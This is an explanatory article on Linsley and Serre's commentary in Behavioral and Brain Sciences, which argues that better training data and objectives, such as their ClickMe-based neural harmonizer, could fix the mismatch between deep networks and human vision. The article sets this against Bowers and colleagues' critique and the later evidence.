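# Linsley and Serre's Commentary on "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision"

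## What Bowers and colleagues argued and how Linsley and Serre answered

Deep neural networks (DNNs) are many-layered computer models that learn the strengths of their internal connections from examples. The networks discussed here learn to name the object in a photograph, and many vision scientists treat them as models of how people and monkeys see. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argued that these networks are poor models of human vision and that the usual evidence in their favour is weak. Linsley and Serre (2023) replied in a two-page commentary, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*. They accepted that the networks fail in these ways and added that the failures are getting worse. They disagreed with Bowers and colleagues about the cause, which they attributed to how engineers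 train the networks.

The exchange took place in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, which selects significant and controversial papers, known as target articles, and prints each with 20 to 40 short commentaries by specialists and a response from the original authors. Specialists who want to comment nominate themselves and then wait for an invitation, according to the journal's *Commentary proposal instructions*. Bowers and colleagues' target article went online on 1 December 2022 and drew 29 commentaries. Linsley and Serre's commentary, article e400 in volume 46, followed on 6 December 2023, a few weeks after they posted it as a preprint. It contains no new experiment, and its one figure comes from a paper they published with two colleagues in 2022.

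Linsley and Serre both build neural networks. Brown University lists Serre as a professor of cognitive and psychological sciences and of computer science, with a doctorate in neuroscience from MIT. Linsley, an assistant professor (research) in the same department, was earlier a postdoctoral researcher with Serre. Much of their joint work gives networks feedback connections like those in the visual cortex. They were not defending DNNs as they stood. In 2018 Serre and two colleagues had reported that ordinary networks struggle to judge whether two shapes are the same, a weakness that Bowers and colleagues also list.

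### Prediction and its confounds

According to Bowers and colleagues, three findings support the claim that DNNs are the best models of human object recognition. DNNs classify photographs more accurately than any other model, and they are also the best at predicting which mistakes people make and at predicting brain recordings, whether from single cells in monkeys or from scans of people. DNNs do score highly on the standard test, which uses ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2017, the last year of the annual ImageNet competition, 29 of the 38 teams scored above 95 percent.

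Bowers and colleagues criticise what they call prediction-based experiments. In these, a researcher shows the same large set of images to a network and to a person or monkey, then computes one number for how well the network's responses predict those of the person or monkey. The images differ in category, size, colour, texture and pose at once, so the researcher can't tell from the number which of these the network used. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one property and compares the results, for instance by comparing responses to photographs and line drawings of the same objects to find out how much shape matters.

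Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict neural responses and behaviour, even when its data come from controlled experiments. One of its datasets records neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system whose cells respond to objects and faces. The experimenters systematically varied the size, position and orientation of the objects, but Brain-Score averages over these variations and gives each network a single score. The IT data were also limited when Bowers and colleagues wrote, coming from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images.

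A good prediction can come from the wrong mechanism. Bowers and colleagues give the example, taken from Guest and Martin, of a digital clock that predicts a mechanical one perfectly but works on entirely different principles. In vision, the likely cause is a confound, a second property that occurs with the one of interest. Animals shaped like elephants also have elephant skin, so a network that responds to skin texture may predict neurons that respond to shape well.

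Marin Dujmović and colleagues, in work that the target article describes, deliberately built such a case. They used representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently each of two systems responds to the images in every pair, then correlates the two sets of differences to give a score. They trained a network on pictures in which a small patch of pixels indicated the category, and positioned the patches so that the distances between them tracked the distances between categories in monkey IT cortex. The network scored as high as networks pre-trained on ImageNet, although it was classifying by the patches. The result shows that a high score can mislead, but not how often the scores of ordinary networks do, because the experimenters had to arrange the patches to get it.

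### What networks fail to explain

Bowers and colleagues' boldest claim is that DNNs account for almost no results from psychological research. They support it with a long list of controlled experiments, most of them about shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues created an image with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but a standard network classified it as an elephant with 63.9 percent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes, such as a camel's, and found that roughening the outline impaired recognition more than cutting up the silhouette and rearranging its parts. People show the opposite pattern. Networks can also do things that people cannot, such as learning arbitrary labels for about a million images of random static.

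Later work has weakened the texture example more than the others. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cat-elephant test confounds the comparison by forcing a choice between conflicting cues. They suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time, for both people and networks, and found no inherent bias towards texture in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. This criticism does not affect the result with camel silhouettes, which contain no texture.

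Bowers and colleagues also see little theoretical reason to expect that training a network only to classify images would lead it to the same solution as human vision. Engineers train most of these networks for that one task, but people also use vision to reason about a scene and act in it, and human vision evolved under many different pressures over millions of years.

### The single-pixel study

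One of the experiments behind the target article shows that a network can reach seemingly perfect accuracy with a strategy very different from a human's. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) started from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in 10 categories, with 6,000 images in each. They enlarged every image to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced a single pixel. The pixel's average position and colour depended on the category, with slight variation between images. In airplane pictures, for example, it was always in roughly the same place and roughly the same colour. A network could therefore learn the categories from either the objects or the pixel.

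They then tested two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, on new images in three versions:

| Test images | What a network that uses shape would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel placed as in training | Score well | Nearly perfect accuracy |
| Pixel taken from another category | Score equally well | At or below chance |
| No planted pixel | Score equally well | Near chance, with ResNet-101 somewhat better |

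Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, so a score below that shows that the networks were systematically naming the category to which the pixel belonged. *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019) reports an earlier version of the study, in which the pixel was identical for every image in a category. Swapping the pixels in that version reduced accuracy to zero.

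These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they, like people, brought earlier experience to the new task. Malhotra and colleagues also ran two further checks on VGG-16. In one, only three of the ten categories carried a planted pixel. The network learned the other seven to nearly 90 percent accuracy but still used the pixel for the three. In the other, the network first learned all ten categories from clean images, again to nearly 90 percent, and then continued training on images with the pixel. Afterwards it could no longer recognize the objects, scoring 0 percent when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when they were absent. Even when only 90 percent of the training images contained a pixel, accuracy on clean images fell from around 90 percent to around 70 percent.

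Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in a particular dataset but people do not use it. Real photographs contain shortcuts too, such as grass behind hares, even though they have no planted pixels.

The study shows how the network behaves more clearly than it shows why. Malhotra and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the network's first layer with fixed filters, modelled on cells in the early visual cortex, that respond to edges and remove fine-grained noise. The network then largely ignored the pixel, though its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from about 95 percent to about 70. This result favours building biological features into the architecture. But they also expected, as earlier work had found, that a network would learn to rely on shape if shape were the most informative feature in its training data. If networks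 learn whichever features are most informative in their training data, the problem may lie in the data, which is close to what Linsley and Serre would argue.

Two other results in the target article bear more directly on this. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) first trained a network to favour shape, then froze 49 of its 50 layers and taught it new categories that it could tell apart either by shape or by a simpler feature, such as the colour of one segment. The network relied on the simpler feature, while people given the same task relied on shape. In another study, networks overlooked how the parts of an object were arranged even after explicit training on such arrangements. Bowers and colleagues concluded from the frozen network that different training histories do not explain why people favour shape and networks do not. That conclusion may be premature, since brief training on shape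 is very different from years of visual experience in childhood. Still, the result is evidence against attributing the mismatch to training data, and Linsley and Serre do not discuss it, although they cite the 2022 study as proof of the mismatch.

### What Bowers and colleagues recommended

Bowers and colleagues wanted modellers to stop competing over predictions and start explaining controlled experiments. They described four ways of going about it:

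- Keep the standard DNNs, but modify their architectures, optimization rules and training environments until they reproduce key psychological results.
- Set aside networks built for engineering purposes and design networks around the psychological findings themselves, as Stephen Grossberg has done for visual illusions and the grouping of contours.
- Build models for abilities that current DNNs lack, such as visual reasoning and generalizing to unfamiliar kinds of image, perhaps by adding symbolic machinery.
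- Let evolutionary algorithms search for network designs, and see whether human-like ones emerge.

This list already includes training, under the option of modifying standard DNNs. So the two sides are closer than Linsley and Serre's summary suggests. In that summary, Bowers and colleagues blame architecture and might move on from DNNs altogether. The two sides differ in what they expect from modified DNNs, which Bowers and colleagues thought worth trying, "if only to highlight how very different approaches are needed".

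### The commentary's argument

Linsley and Serre put their money on that option. Their reasoning runs in four steps.

1. The mismatch between DNNs and people is widespread and growing. Maps of the image regions that people use to recognize objects, collected through an online game called ClickMe, agree less and less with the regions that matter to DNNs as the DNNs become more accurate on ImageNet.
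2. Training on human data reduces the mismatch. When Linsley, Serre and their colleagues added the ClickMe maps to the training of DNNs, with a method they call the neural harmonizer, the networks' strategies moved closer to people's.
3. The likely cause is therefore the training: the data from which networks learn and the objective functions that guide the learning.
4. Researchers should therefore change the data and the objectives, making both more like those of a living animal, before they give up on DNNs.

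The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support because it infers the cause of a problem from the fact that a treatment worked. Linsley and Serre state this step cautiously, as something they "believe".

Linsley and Serre describe their goal as aligning DNNs with humans. Alignment here means only that a network recognizes objects by a visual strategy like a person's. In AI safety, the term usually concerns whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended.

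The commentary's full title ends with the words "and learning algorithms", which could also mislead, because Linsley and Serre want to change the objective function rather than the learning algorithm in the ordinary sense. The objective function is the quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. For most of the networks in this debate, it measures how well the network labels photographs, whereas an animal presumably learns towards something else. A learning algorithm is ordinarily the procedure that adjusts a network's connections. For DNNs this is nearly always gradient descent, which changes each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error, using backpropagation to calculate how much each connection contributed to that error. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way, but Linsley and Serre do not propose replacing either method. They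 praise both, and credit their success with inspiring a search for versions that a brain could carry out.

Linsley and Serre also concede a lot. They dispute none of the failures that Bowers and colleagues list. They grant that mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience have improved networks at grouping, reasoning and predicting neural activity, and much of the work they cite for this is their own. They say that earlier attempts to train networks on more natural data, using video from head-mounted cameras, had yielded little, perhaps because the datasets were too small. They think the objective functions that would produce human-like vision have very likely not been discovered yet, and that Bowers and colleagues "may well be right" that biological vision calls for an entirely new class of models.

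Linsley and Serre stay with DNNs because they see no viable alternative. They require a viable model to rival people on visual tasks, which in practice means it must be image-computable, or able to take photographs as input. Grossberg's networks do not meet that standard, and neither does Irving Biederman's theory that people recognize objects from simple parts and the relations between them. Bowers and colleagues reject the standard. In their view, a model that explains why people see an illusion offers more insight into human vision than the networks at the top of Brain-Score, even if it cannot process a photograph.

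## The evidence that more accurate networks recognize objects less as people do

Linsley and Serre base their claim that the mismatch is widespread and growing mostly on evidence from the game ClickMe. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurately the game measures what people use to recognize an object and how accurately a computed map shows what a network uses.

### The two games

ClickMe grew out of Clicktionary, a two-player game that Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* One player, the teacher, saw a photograph and dragged the mouse over its most informative parts. The other, the student, started with a blank screen, saw only those parts appear, and typed a guess. Teachers had to place each patch close to the one before, so they could not scatter patches over the picture. Averaging over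 many pairs of players gave a feature importance map for each image. Players agreed closely. When the researchers split them at random into two groups, the groups' average maps correlated at 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in another. But pairing players online was hard, and the game never covered more than a few hundred images.

In *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues solved this by replacing the student with a DNN. In their game, ClickMe, a player saw a photograph and its category and painted the parts that mattered most, while the network classified the object from those parts alone. The round ended when the network's top five predictions included the correct category, or after seven seconds. Players earned points when the network recognized the object quickly, and high scorers won prizes. The 1,235 players averaged 380 images each and produced 472,946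 maps of 196,499 different images. They mostly marked faces on animals, and parts such as wheels and engines on vehicles.

A player who wants points might learn to mark what helps the network instead of what helps a person. Linsley and colleagues checked for this in 2018 and found that ClickMe maps correlated strongly with Clicktionary maps of the same images. They also asked 120 people to spot animals in briefly flashed, partly hidden pictures. People shown the highest-ranked ClickMe pixels reached their best accuracy with 6 percent of the image visible, while people shown the pixels that draw attention when viewers have no task needed the whole image. The ClickMe features are therefore enough for quick recognition, though people may use others as well.

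Linsley and Serre write that ClickMe covers about 25 percent of ImageNet, but its 196,499 images are only about 15 percent of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The higher figure probably comes from the 2018 paper, which assigns 329,036 "images and importance maps" to training. That is 25.7 percent of 1.28 million, but it exceeds the number of different images, so it must count some images more than once. The error matters little for this part of the argument, because the comparison between people and networks used only ClickMe images from ImageNet's separate validation set.

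### From pixels to a percentage

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They used the gradient to map which pixels were important to each of 84 networks. A network gives an image a score for each category, and the gradient measures how much a score would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. Pixels with a large effect count as important. The method works on any of these networks without special settings.

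For each image they then ranked the pixels by importance to people and by importance to the network, and correlated the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). They averaged over images and divided by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players:

human alignment = average correlation between human and network maps ÷ 0.66

A network that scored 100 percent would match people as well as one half of the players matches the other. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38 percent, which implies a raw correlation of only about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate of the 84 at 85.8 percent, scored 22 percent, no better than BagNet33, which is only 63 percent accurate. The trade-off remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, so it does not depend on fine detail. It also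 appeared with the Clicktionary maps.

Fel and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses no network. They averaged all the ClickMe maps and used the result as the prediction for every image. This average map favours the centre, because objects in ImageNet tend to sit in the middle of the picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than using the same map for every image. This is strong evidence that the mismatch is widespread, however one interprets the trend.

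The use of gradients is harder to defend. A gradient describes the effect of a minute change to a pixel, which is not the same as the effect of covering an ear. A network that is already certain of its answer may have almost no gradient at an ear on which it depends. Different methods also give very different maps of the same network, as Linsley and colleagues had themselves found in 2017 when they compared one network, VGG16, with the Clicktionary maps:

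| Method of mapping VGG16 | What it estimates | Correlation with people's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | The local effect of each pixel on the decision | 0.03 |
| Class activation mapping | Where in the image the object lies | 0.10 and 0.06, in two experiments |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Each pixel's share of responsibility for the decision | 0.33 |

Only the 0.33 differed reliably from zero. Gradient maps are a type of sensitivity analysis, the family of methods that gave the lowest figure. The 2022 paper's appendix has a similar case, in which the vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, scored 28.7 percent when measured by its gradients. A map of the same network's attention, an internal weighting of the patches, correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.39.

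None of this removes the trend, because Fel and colleagues measured every network in the same way and the claim is about how the networks rank. But the percentages are weak evidence of how humanlike any single network is. Gradients may also have become a poorer guide to what networks use as the networks have changed.

### How people and networks use the features

Fel and colleagues ran another experiment that avoids this problem because it requires no map of the network. It tests how an observer uses the important features, not only where they are. They recruited 199 people online and showed them 200 images from Clicktionary, half of which showed animals. Each person had 550 milliseconds (650 according to the paper's appendix) to press a key for "animal" or "not animal", and the picture was on screen for the first 400. The time pressure was meant to limit the brain's use of feedback connections,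 which most DNNs lack.

Each grey picture showed 1 to 100 percent of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked, starting with the most important, against a scrambled background. The networks classified the same pictures as people did, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if the most likely of its 1,000 categories was an animal. For people and each network, the researchers plotted accuracy, adjusted for performance on whole images, against the share of marked pixels shown, then compared the curves. Again, the more accurate networks were less like people. BagNet33 was the most like people, and an ordinary vision transformer needed more of the object than people did.

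This result makes it less likely that the trade-off is a by-product of gradients. But it still depends partly on where the features are, because the pictures showed only what people had marked, so a network that recognizes a speedboat partly by the water had less information to use. The three measures also agree with each other less than one might expect from their similar trade-offs. Across the networks not trained on human maps, ClickMe scores correlated at 0.77 with Clicktionary scores and at 0.51 with scores on the speeded experiment. Scores on Clicktionary and the speeded experiment correlated at 0.21, which is not significant, even though the experiment took its images and hidden regions from Clicktionary.

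### Recordings from monkeys

Linsley and Serre cite only evidence about human perception and behaviour for a growing mismatch, and their commentary never mentions Brain-Score. In their response, however, Bowers and colleagues credit Linsley and Serre, as well as Hermann and colleagues in another commentary, with noting that better object recognizers now do worse on Brain-Score. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), from Linsley and Serre's laboratory, reported that finding in a separate paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*.

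That paper starts with 104 networks and three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score website. On all three, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. The paper then turns to recordings of responses to colour photographs that resemble ImageNet's more closely. Brain scans of two monkeys had located areas of IT that respond selectively to faces. Electrodes implanted there recorded 63 neurons from two areas in one monkey and 32 neurons from one area in the other.

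The two monkeys saw different sets of only 14 images each. While the monkey looked at a red dot, an image appeared for 200 milliseconds at a time, in a new position each time. The positions formed a 16-by-16 grid for one monkey and a 7-by-7 grid for the other. Every part of the image therefore fell in turn within the region of the visual field that drives the recorded neurons, which produced a map of each neuron's activity across the image.

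The researchers scored each network by fitting a weighted combination of its units to the neurons' responses, then using it to predict the responses to an image left out of the fit. Across 135 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet again tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. A small version of ConvNext, with 74.3 percent accuracy, predicted them as well as a much larger network with 84.9 percent. The reason may be a difference visible in the maps. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings that go with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

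These maps are detailed, but they come from only two animals, 28 pictures, and neurons in areas chosen because they respond to faces. Shifting a picture to hundreds of positions yields many measurements but no new pictures. The scores are also prediction-based, and the caution that Bowers and colleagues apply to increases in such scores applies to decreases too.

### The 2025 measurements

Newer networks have since replaced those of 2022 and 2023, and Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the comparisons with a larger set in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. On the Brain-Score data, networks predicted IT responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, where they explained roughly half of the variation. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse.

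They found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library on the mapped recordings. Of these networks, 111 matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture, and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

The peak in alignment on ClickMe moved to an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images altered slightly to fool it. This network captured about half of the variation in people's maps, and alignment dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixels, and gradients measure that sensitivity. The network may therefore rely on features more like those people use, or its gradient maps may just be cleaner.

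Linsley, Feng and Serre also word their conclusion more cautiously than before, writing that alignment is "plateauing—and in some cases worsening". We would expect a plateau if networks already predict the older recordings nearly as well as possible. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a network predicts one monkey's neurons with how well another monkey's neurons predict them. On the IT recordings most used in Brain-Score, models already reach about 90 percent of the monkey-to-monkey level. Small differences between good networks may mean little near such a ceiling, but the ceiling can't explain why some accurate networks score well below older ones.

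Whether scale itself causes a decline is a separate matter. The networks in all of these comparisons came ready-made and differ in design, data and training at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of images. They scored each one on recordings from four visual areas, including IT, and on how well its confusions between objects matched those of primates. The fitted curves, with *C* for the amount of computation used in training (in units of 10¹³ operations), were:

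- match with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)
- match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

In both, the last term shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, so the match with neurons levels off at 0.48, while the match with behaviour keeps rising towards a perfect match of 1. Ten times the computation removes only about 13 percent of the remaining gap, and the prediction that the match approaches 1 is an extrapolation far beyond the networks tested.

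Gokce and Schrimpf report that the neural match levels off rather than falls. Their curves could hardly have shown a fall, because the formula they used can level off but cannot turn down. They also trained their networks on curated image collections rather than billions of pictures from the internet. Still, the study weakens the idea that increasing size alone makes networks worse models of the brain. The declines that Linsley and his colleagues found may depend on something else in how engineers build the most accurate networks, or may begin only at larger scales.

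### Measures on which networks have become more human-like

Others have also reported a rise in behavioural match. In a commentary in the same issue as Linsley and Serre's, Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos argued that the failures of DNNs are a snapshot in time. Some networks now match or outperform people on many kinds of image distortion that networks used to handle badly. Newer networks also make errors somewhat more like people's, whereas the errors of earlier ones looked nothing like them. Some networks now favour shape over texture about as much as people do.

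In their response, Bowers and colleagues summarize this by saying that a transformer trained on 4 billion images does much better on behavioural benchmarks. Wichmann and his co-authors do not give the 4 billion figure, but they cite work on a very large vision transformer for the result on shape. Linsley, Feng and Serre accept the general point. In 2025 they wrote that networks' recognition decisions have become more like people's as accuracy has increased, in the pattern of errors as well as their number.

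These results can all be true because the tests measure different things. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, including Wichmann and Geirhos, 2024) examined 80 networks with scores on 69 measures of similarity to human or monkey vision. The average correlation between measures was 0.198. The two networks that ranked highest overall on Brain-Score ranked only 71st and 75th on its neural data. Among 42 networks with ClickMe scores, those scores did not correlate significantly with any other measure. The threshold for significance was strict and the sample was small, so the analysis could have missed a modest correlation, but probably not a strong one.

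A network can thus make mistakes more like people's while relying less on the parts of the picture that people use. Linsley and Serre call the mismatch "pervasive and worsening". The ClickMe maps support "worsening" well and the IT recordings support it less surely, but the errors that networks make do not support it.

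## The neural harmonizer and what it shows about the cause

Linsley and Serre blame data and objective functions because DNNs became more like people when ClickMe maps were added to their training. The method, called the neural harmonizer, comes from the 2022 paper by Fel and colleagues. They wanted something that would work with any network that learns by gradient descent, without making it less accurate. Building biological mechanisms into networks had usually meant redesigning each network, and had often made it less accurate.

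### How the harmonizer works

Ordinary training penalizes a network for giving a photograph the wrong label. The harmonizer adds a penalty for treating the wrong parts of the photograph as important. For each training image that has a ClickMe map, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the network's own map from the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel.
2. Blur and shrink both maps repeatedly, to get coarser and coarser versions of each.
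3. Standardize every version by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each scale and add up the distances.
6. Add the ordinary classification loss and weight decay, a penalty on large connection strengths.

Training then adjusts the network to make the total as small as possible:

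loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ [z(Pᵢ(g(f, x)))]⁺ − [z(Pᵢ(φ))]⁺ ‖₂ + CCE(f, x, y) + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- x is the image, y its correct label, f the network and θⱼ one of its connection strengths.
- g(f, x) is the network's map, and φ is the human map, in which each pixel's value is the probability that a player marked it.
- Pᵢ gives the version of a map at scale i, and P₁ leaves the map as it is.
- z standardizes a map, and the raised plus sign keeps only its positive part.
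- ‖ ‖₂ is the ordinary distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels.
- CCE is the categorical cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the map penalty and the weight decay count.

For a picture of four pixels at a single scale, the human map might be (0, 0, 2, 6). The map's average is 2 and its standard deviation is about 2.449, so standardizing gives (−0.816, −0.816, 0, 1.633). Setting the negative values to zero leaves the positive part, (0, 0, 0, 1.633). If the network's map is (6, 2, 0, 0), with the most importance on the first pixel instead of the last, its positive part after standardizing is (1.633, 0, 0, 0). The distance between the two positive parts is √(1.633² + 1.633²), or about 2.31.

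If the network's map is instead (0, 0, 1, 3), the distance is 0. Its values are half the human ones, but standardizing removes differences in overall size. The penalty also discards some information. The third pixel matters somewhat to people, but it drops out because its value is exactly average.

Fel and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer this way. They trained each network on the whole ImageNet training set, but applied the map penalty only to images that had a ClickMe map.

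### Results on the measure that the harmonizer trains

The vision transformer changed most. Its alignment with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, or from about 0.19 to 0.48 in raw correlation. It also became 4 percent more accurate on ImageNet, with no change to its architecture. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved in similar ways, while EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate.

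Some of the transformer's gain in accuracy may come from the new training settings rather than the human maps. Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same settings but without the map penalty, and confirmed that both models matched their published accuracy. They describe no such check for the transformer.

The rise in alignment is harder to interpret because the harmonizer trains a network's gradient maps to resemble the ClickMe maps, and the alignment score measures that same resemblance. The test images were new to the networks, so the training did carry over to other photographs. But gradients reflect only minute changes to pixels, so a network might acquire human-looking gradients and still depend on the grass behind the hare, a possibility that other tests have to rule out.

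### Tests that the harmonizer did not train for

Harmonized networks also scored better on the Clicktionary maps, which come from different images and a game between two people. This result makes it less likely that the networks had learned a quirk of ClickMe, but the comparison still relies on gradients.

In a speeded experiment with partly hidden pictures, the accuracy of harmonized networks, especially the transformer, rose more like people's as more of the object became visible. Fel and colleagues found this surprising, since nothing in the training required it. The result is good evidence that the harmonizer changes what networks use to recognize an object, but weaker evidence that they combine the parts as people do, because the pictures showed only the kind of region the harmonizer had trained them to rely on.

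The test furthest from the training used the recordings from IT cortex. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) harmonized six networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. They compared each one with whichever of 135 ordinary networks predicted the neurons best, and averaged the results:

| Recording | t, with 5 degrees of freedom | p |
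|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1, middle lateral area | 5.30 | below 0.01 |
| Monkey 1, posterior lateral area | 6.11 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey 2, middle lateral area | 6.89 | below 0.001 |

The harmonized networks did better in all three cases. The statistics have five degrees of freedom, which is consistent with a comparison across six networks. They therefore suggest that other harmonized networks would also do well on the same recordings, but they provide little evidence about other monkeys or pictures.

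The harmonizer may also help simply by making networks pay more attention to faces. ClickMe players mostly marked the faces of animals, and the experimenters recorded neurons from areas they chose because those areas respond to faces. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of neurons could bias the results. They are somewhat reassured by the harmonizer's success, because its maps are of objects and ImageNet has no category for faces, but this is weak evidence against the bias if the maps of animals mostly mark faces.

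Another of their analyses fits the same explanation. They used CRAFT, which breaks down a network's predictions into recurring visual features, to find what drove predictions for the posterior lateral area. The main features in a harmonized ResNet-50 were parts of faces, arms and heads, while those in an ordinary ResNet-50 were the background, oriented edges, and a mixture of head, body, arm and hand. Testing harmonized networks on Brain-Score's recordings of responses to objects would help distinguish a general improvement from a preference for faces, but the paper's main results do not include that test.

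Linsley, Feng and Serre also report that harmonized networks respond in a more human-like way to images altered to fool them. Together, the tests are good evidence that the harmonizer changes how networks behave, and not just their gradients, at least on photographs of objects.

### From a treatment that works to a cause

Linsley and colleagues considered two explanations for the mismatch with IT. The data and training routines might lead networks to the wrong features, or the architectures might be a poor match for the visual cortex. They tested the first explanation by changing the training. The harmonized networks did well, so Linsley and colleagues concluded that the mismatch in architecture was "far less of a problem" than the training. Linsley and Serre make the same inference more tentatively in their commentary.

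Part of this inference is sound. Each network became more like people without a change in architecture, so its architecture was not what had prevented that gain. This counts against any claim that current kinds of DNN cannot learn to use the parts of an object that people use.

But the experiment varied only the training, so it cannot show that architecture matters less than training. Harmonized networks also leave a large gap, explaining only 50 to 60 percent of the variation in the neurons' activity. Linsley and colleagues suggest that more human maps might close this gap, but a different architecture might also do so.

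More importantly, a remedy need not reverse the cause of a problem. Glasses correct short sight, but a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. The harmonizer gives the network an end product of human vision, a map of what people find important. Children don't learn to recognize hares by studying such maps. People may favour a hare's head because of what they have seen, because of how evolution wired their visual systems, or because heads reveal what an animal is about to do. The ClickMe maps would look the same in each case and the harmonizer would work equally well, so we can't infer from its success which explanation is right.

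Even if the cause lies in the training, the harmonizer cannot show whether the data or the objective is responsible, because it changes both. The human maps are new data, and the penalty for departing from them is a new objective. It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the detail of the human maps, since even the average ClickMe map matched people better than about half of the ordinary networks did. Harmonizing a network with that one average map, or with plain outlines of the objects, would show how much of the gain comes from learning to ignore the background.

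Linsley and colleagues do not claim to have found how biological vision develops. They call the harmonizer a partial solution and "only a short-term solution", and expect networks to do better still if they could learn about the world more as primates do. This hope is reasonable, but the harmonizer experiments do not test it.

### The missing controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues built their case on controlled experiments, so a convincing answer would show harmonized networks succeeding on those experiments where ordinary ones failed. The speeded experiment comes closest, because it changes how much of the object is visible and compares the effects on people and networks. But the main experiments on harmonized networks include none of the target article's shape tests, so they don't show whether a harmonized network still recognizes a camel's silhouette after its parts are rearranged.

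*MindSet*, a toolbox of images and scripts for testing DNNs on 30 psychological findings, offers a convenient way to test Linsley and Serre's explanation. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Bowers and several of his co-authors on the target article, introduced the toolbox and ran several networks on a range of its datasets to illustrate how demanding the tests are. If Linsley and Serre are right about the cause, a harmonized network should do better on many of these tests than the ordinary version.

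There is reason to doubt that it would do so on all of them, because a ClickMe map records which parts of an object matter but not how they fit together. A network could match the map of a camel perfectly and still classify an image as a camel when the head and feet were swapped.

### The case for architecture

The argument for new architectures is strongest when it concerns the arrangement of parts. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues write that there are good reasons to think "major architectural innovations may be necessary", and their example is encoding the relations between parts. They cite the failure of explicit training on such relations, as well as the views of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, the network that set off the present wave of deep learning. Hinton thinks that networks will need a way to represent wholes, their parts, and the position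 of each part within the whole to understand images as people do, and he has been designing new architectures to do this.

Linsley and Serre cite another commentary for support, *For deep networks, the whole equals the sum of the parts*, by Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2023). It describes an attempt to teach convolutional networks three relations that people grasp from a few examples: whether two things are the same or different, whether a point lies inside or outside a closed contour, and which of two polygons has more sides. The networks could already classify objects, and with further training they could do better than chance on the training pictures, but they fell back to chance on new kinds of display. They had learned something that correlated with the right answer in training rather than the relation itself.

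Kellman and his co-authors argue that convolutional networks lack any mechanism for extracting abstract relations and suggest adding one. But their experiments don't prove that the architecture is at fault. A network can fail to learn a relation because it can't represent it, or because the training rewarded something easier, as in the single-pixel study. Kellman and his co-authors say that finding the sources of the differences will take more work. Another commentary, by German and Jacobs, looks for human-like representations of parts in variational autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct images instead of naming them. Using these networks would change the training objective more than the architecture.

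Linsley and Serre have produced some of the best evidence that architecture matters. Ordinary DNNs mostly pass information in one direction, from the image to the answer. In papers such as *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (2018), they and their colleagues added recurrent connections, which let units influence one another repeatedly, and this helped networks group the parts of a scene. Linsley and Serre cite that work in their commentary, then turn to training as "the other fundamental difference" between networks and animals. They don't explain why they attribute the failures on shape and arrangement to training rather than to the lack of recurrent connections.

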